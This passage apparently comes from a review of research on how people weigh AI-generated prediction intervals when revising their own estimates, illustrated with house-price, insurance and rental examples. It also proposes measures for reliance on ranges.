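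What people want to be true can also affect how they read an interval. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found that ambiguous ranges encourage motivated reasoning. A landlord might read "$2,300 to $3,300" as "probably about $3,200", while a tenant reads it as "probably about $2,400".

### First estimates inside the interval

The user's first guess of $2,400 lies inside the range of $2,300 to $3,300, so they may see no reason to change it. Whether they should change it depends on how accurate the guess is. If the range is an 80 percent interval from a normal distribution, its standard deviation is about $390, and this user should raise their guess by about $150. A letting agent who made the same guess, but whose errors have a standard deviation of only $50, should raise it by about $6. If both stayed at $2,400, they would both have a weight of 0, although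 only the agent would be right to stay there.

A narrower range of $2,700 to $2,900 has the same midpoint but excludes the guess. Its standard deviation is about $78, so the user should give the midpoint a weight of 0.94 and answer about $2,775.

In the 11 of their 12 studies that allowed it, Gaertig and Simmons checked whether an interval affects people differently depending on where their first estimate falls. They sorted the estimates of participants who never saw the interval by the one they would have seen. The next table gives results from three studies. The first two rows are average weights of advice, and the last two are the share of cases in which people chose the advisor's number over their own.

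| Task and interval | Inside, interval hidden | Inside, interval shown | Outside, interval hidden | Outside, interval shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football points, 75% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| COVID-19 deaths, 95% | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Other people's survey answers, 75% | 25% | 23% | 37% | 45% |
| Other people's survey answers, 95% | 32% | 28% | 36% | 46% |

Showing the interval significantly increased how much people followed the prediction in eight of the 11 studies when their first estimate was outside the interval. When their first estimate was inside it, showing the interval significantly increased how much they followed the prediction in two studies and reduced it in one, on COVID-19 deaths. Showing an interval therefore seems to increase how much people follow a prediction mainly when the interval excludes their own estimate.

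The football study also shows why a researcher needs a group that never sees the interval. Even in that group, the average weight was 0.24 for estimates inside the hidden interval and 0.53 for those outside. Estimates inside an interval tend to be closer to the prediction, and people often leave an estimate alone when the advice is close to it. A researcher who compared inside and outside estimates only among people who saw the interval would wrongly attribute this gap to the interval.

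It is less clear that people consciously use the interval to check their own predictions. In the survey study, participants who saw an interval rated the advisor's predictions as more accurate (5.7 or 5.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.4 without one), but rated their own no differently on average. Some of those whose predictions were outside the interval may have lost confidence while others gained it, which the average would not show.

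### What a wider interval means

The survey study also compared interval widths. For a best guess of 56 people out of 100, some participants saw a 75 percent interval of 50 to 62 and others saw a 95 percent interval of 46 to 66. The two groups chose the advisor's number about equally often, in 40.6 and 40.8 percent of cases. With no interval, participants chose it in 34.8 percent of cases.

Both intervals come from a distribution with a standard deviation of about 5, and the second is wider only because it has to contain the answer more often. People had no reason to give the same prediction less weight when it came with the wider interval, so this result does not show that they ignore uncertainty. To test how people respond to uncertainty, a researcher has to keep the stated probability the same and vary the spread of the distribution.

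### House prices with intervals of different widths

Holstein and colleagues varied the width of the interval. In their first experiment, 80 people recruited online in the United States each estimated the prices of 12 houses. They were shown each house's living space, its number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the median household income of the area. After making a first estimate, they saw an interval from a simulated AI system and could revise their answer.

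The researchers prepared intervals for 120 houses, with stated uncertainties from 3 to 90 percent. For a $100,000 house, an uncertainty of 3 percent means the interval extends $3,000 on either side of the midpoint. Half the participants learned that the interval reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Each group completed a tutorial on its kind of uncertainty, and only people who passed a comprehension check continued. The researchers kept weights between 0 and 1.2, allowing a small overshoot because participants did not see the midpoint.

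They then fitted a regression to the weights. For data uncertainty and a first estimate outside the interval, it gives

weight = 0.876 − 0.338 × uncertainty,

where an uncertainty of 90 percent is 0.9. A first estimate inside the interval lowers the weight by 0.574, but this reduction shrinks as the interval widens. We can use the coefficients to calculate the typical weight for narrow and wide intervals.

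| Label on the interval | Outside, ±10% | Outside, ±90% | Inside, ±10% | Inside, ±90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data uncertainty | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Knowledge uncertainty | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

People relied less on wider intervals when their first estimate was outside the interval, but hardly responded to width when it was inside. The label for the source of uncertainty had no significant effect, although reliance showed a weak trend towards falling faster with width when the label was knowledge uncertainty (p = 0.08).

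Wider intervals also contain more first estimates, which lowers the average weight further. Suppose intervals of ±10 percent contain 10 percent of first estimates and intervals of ±90 percent contain 80 percent. With the fitted weights for data uncertainty, the average weight falls from 0.79 to 0.38. If the wide intervals had also contained 10 percent of first estimates, it would have fallen only to 0.55. A researcher who reports only the two averages will overstate how much people adjust to uncertainty.

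Holstein and colleagues describe a first estimate that falls inside the interval as a confirmed prior belief. This confirmation means very little when the interval is wide. An interval of ±90 percent around $2,800 runs from $280 to $5,320, so almost any guess about the rent would count as confirmed.

The drop of 0.574 may also overstate the effect of seeing one's estimate inside the interval. Everyone in the experiment saw an interval, so the researchers could not measure the gap that would have existed without one and subtract it. Gaertig and Simmons could.

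### Splitting the uncertainty by source

In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of 16 houses. Everyone saw an interval for the total uncertainty, which ranged from 5 to 90 percent. One group also saw how much of each kind of uncertainty the prediction had, rated "very low", "low", "high" or "very high". Each person in this group saw all 16 combinations of the two ratings.

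Showing people the uncertainty split by source did not detectably change their average reliance. The mean weight was 0.475 for people who saw only the total and 0.446 for people who saw the split (p = 0.315). In an exploratory analysis, people rejected advice more often when they could see that one of its sources of uncertainty was high, though the evidence was clearer for data uncertainty (p = 0.026) than for knowledge uncertainty (p = 0.053).

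Within the group that saw the split, reliance depended strongly on how uncertain the prediction was. The mean weight was 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. In the latter case the median was 0, so at least half of the responses gave the prediction no weight, and the mean of 0.18 comes from the rest.

First estimates inside the interval again account for part of this fall. For first estimates outside it, the fitted weights fall from 0.83 to 0.32, a large drop but smaller than the one in the raw means.

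Participants responded about equally to the two sources of uncertainty. Raising data uncertainty from very low to very high reduced the weight by 0.27, and the same change in knowledge uncertainty reduced it by 0.24. Raising either kind also widened the interval, so participants could have produced this pattern by looking only at the interval and ignoring the labels. Testing whether the labels matter requires comparing intervals of the same width with different labels, as the first experiment did.

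### A study in which the source mattered

In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) did find a difference between the two sources. Their 240 participants predicted health insurance costs in a two-stage experiment. Communicating either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance on the AI's predictions, and data uncertainty reduced it more. Participants were also slightly more satisfied with the system and found it more useful when it communicated uncertainty.

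*Layers of Uncertainty*, a 2025 abstract by the same researchers, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that high uncertainty of either kind lowered trust compared with the prediction alone, while low uncertainty raised it. The overall reduction in reliance may therefore depend on how many of the predictions had high uncertainty.

| | Holstein and colleagues, experiment 1 | Holstein and colleagues, experiment 2 | Asrzad and colleagues |
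|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| Task | house prices | house prices | health insurance costs |
| Main comparison | data or knowledge label | total uncertainty or its two parts | each kind of uncertainty or none |
| Baseline without uncertainty | no | no | yes |
| Difference between sources | not detected | not detected | data uncertainty reduced reliance more |

Only Asrzad and colleagues could conclude that showing uncertainty reduced reliance, because their baseline was a prediction shown without it. Holstein and colleagues could compare wide intervals with narrow ones, but not with a prediction that had no interval.

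The larger sample may explain why Asrzad and colleagues could detect a difference between the sources, but it does not explain the direction of that difference. In the first house-price experiment, the trend was in the opposite direction, with knowledge uncertainty reducing reliance more. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval of about −0.36 to 0.02 for the difference in slopes, so if data uncertainty had the steeper effect in that task, the difference was probably small.

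The difference between the tasks is a more plausible explanation. Insurance costs depend on accidents and illnesses that nobody can foresee, so participants may have taken data uncertainty as a sign that prediction was hopeless. House prices seem more knowable, so a system that lacks knowledge of them may seem incompetent. An experiment that used both tasks with the same display could test this.

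Fox and Ülkümen (2011) review evidence that people distinguish between uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from missing knowledge. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, tested how this distinction affects how people judge range predictions. In one study, 199 people evaluated statements about the total points in two basketball games, one already played and one due that night. The statements varied from an exact total of 203 points to a range of 140 to 260.

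People thought better of forecasters who gave narrow ranges for the past game, where the answer was knowable. They preferred ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide for the future game. A moderately wide range can therefore seem credible when people attribute the uncertainty to chance. This makes the strong negative effect of data uncertainty on insurance predictions more surprising. But Rude and colleagues measured how people judged the forecasters, not how far they followed the forecasts.

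### How the source should affect the weight

The source of uncertainty ought to matter, because chance variation usually spoils the user's estimate as well as the model's. Suppose part of an apartment's rent is random, in the sense that neither the user nor the model can foresee it. Let k_h and k_a be the standard deviations of the user's and the model's errors about the predictable part, and let v be the variance of the random part. If these are all independent,

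expected squared error = (1 − w)² × k_h² + w² × k_a² + v.

The weight w does not affect v, so the optimal weight is

w* = k_h² / (k_h² + k_a²).

Random variation raises the error of every possible answer equally, so it gives the user no reason to prefer their own answer. The next table compares two predictions with the same 80 percent interval of $2,300 to $3,300, assuming that k_h is $250.

| Main source of uncertainty | Model's error about the predictable part | Random part | Optimal weight | Best final estimate |
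|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | $100 | $377 | 0.86 | $2,745 |
| Knowledge | $377 | $100 | 0.31 | $2,522 |

The two intervals look identical, but the user should move almost three times as far toward the midpoint of the first. The earlier calculation of a 0.37 weight for this interval treated the user's errors as independent of the model's, but they are not independent when both miss the same random variation.

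By this benchmark, the insurance participants responded in the wrong direction if they relied less on predictions with data uncertainty than on predictions with an equal amount of knowledge uncertainty. But a user who knows about the bus depot can foresee some of the variation that the model's inputs don't explain, and should give the model less weight. The house-price participants saw only four features of each house, so they had little knowledge of this kind.

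### Whether the falls in reliance were appropriate

Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether reliance was appropriate, but their method for generating the advice provides some evidence. In the first experiment, they moved each midpoint away from the true price by 0.75 times the stated uncertainty, in a random direction. The midpoint was therefore off by 7.5 percent for an interval of ±10 percent and by 45 percent for one of ±60 percent. (A rule that no advice could be below zero changed some of the widest intervals.) Wider intervals had less accurate midpoints, so people were right to rely on them less.

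How much less depends on how accurate participants' own estimates were, which the study does not report. The next table gives the optimal weight for three possible levels of accuracy, assuming that the user's errors are independent of the shift.

| Stated uncertainty | Midpoint's error | Optimal weight if the user is typically off by 15% | by 30% | by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
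| 30% | 22.5% | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 45% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 67.5% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

People whose first estimate was outside the interval lowered the weight they gave the prediction from about 0.84 to between 0.42 and 0.57 as uncertainty rose from 10 to 90 percent. That drop is roughly right for someone whose own estimates are typically off by 60 percent. Someone who is typically off by 30 percent should have lowered the weight to 0.16, so the same drop would mean they had relied far too much on the widest intervals.

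People whose first estimate was inside the interval gave the midpoint a weight of about 0.3 at every width, although the optimal weight falls steeply in all three columns as the interval widens. They probably relied too little on narrow intervals, but this added little to their error, because an estimate inside a narrow interval is already close to the midpoint.

In the second experiment, the researchers moved the midpoint by a random amount plus a term that grew with knowledge uncertainty but not with data uncertainty. The midpoint was therefore less accurate when knowledge uncertainty was high, but not when data uncertainty was high. Participants reduced their reliance about equally for both. The true prices did not justify their response to data uncertainty, but participants could not have known this. They saw a wider interval and reasonably took it to mean a less accurate midpoint.

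The labels in the first experiment had a similar problem. The midpoints' errors followed the same rule whichever label people saw, so someone who correctly reasoned that the source of uncertainty should matter would have gained nothing by acting on that reasoning. To test whether people use this information well, researchers need advice whose errors match the stated source of uncertainty.

### Measures suited to ranges

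The nearest edge of an interval is often a better reference point than its midpoint. If the interval contains the true value and the first estimate is outside, any move up to the nearest edge must reduce the error. Moving further may or may not help. A researcher can therefore calculate

edge movement = (u2 − u1) / (nearest edge − u1)

for first estimates outside the interval. Suppose the user starts at $2,400 and sees a range of $2,600 to $3,000.

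| Final estimate | Weight on the midpoint | Edge movement |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| $2,500 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $2,600 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $2,800 | 1 | 2 |

An edge movement below 1 means that the user's final estimate is still outside the interval. The midpoint weight does not show this, since a weight of 0.25 could leave the user inside one interval but outside another. Edge movement has the same weakness as other ratios when the first estimate is very close to the edge, so researchers should also report the distance in dollars.

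When people's first estimates are already inside the interval, they don't have to move to reach its edge, so researchers can instead report how many people kept their estimate, moved it toward the midpoint or moved it away from the midpoint. The split that Gaertig and Simmons used is a good starting point, because their hidden-interval group shows how much people would have moved their estimates without seeing the interval.

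Researchers can also ask users for their own range before and after they see the model's. Suppose the user in the rental example first guesses an 80 percent range of $2,016 to $2,784, which implies a standard deviation of $300. If they correctly combine this with the model's range of $2,300 to $3,300, treating the errors as normal and independent, their new range should be about $2,244 to $2,854. The centre moves from $2,400 to $2,549, and the width falls from $768 to $610.

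Like the measure in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, revised ranges would show the model's influence on a user who keeps $2,400 as their best guess but becomes more confident in it. Researchers can evaluate the revised ranges with the interval score. However, participants have to give twice as many numbers, and some will find it hard to say what an 80 percent range is.

Researchers can also find out how each user reads the interval. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* used questions about how likely ranges of different sizes were to contain the true value. In the rental example, a researcher could ask for the chance that the rent is between $2,700 and $2,900. Someone who thinks every rent in the interval of $2,300 to $3,300 is equally likely would say 20 percent, since $200 is a fifth of the interval's width. Someone who thinks the rent is probably near one end or the other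 would say almost zero. The researcher could then calculate the best final estimate for that reading and compare it with the user's final estimate. This would separate people who misread the interval from people who read it correctly but gave it the wrong weight.
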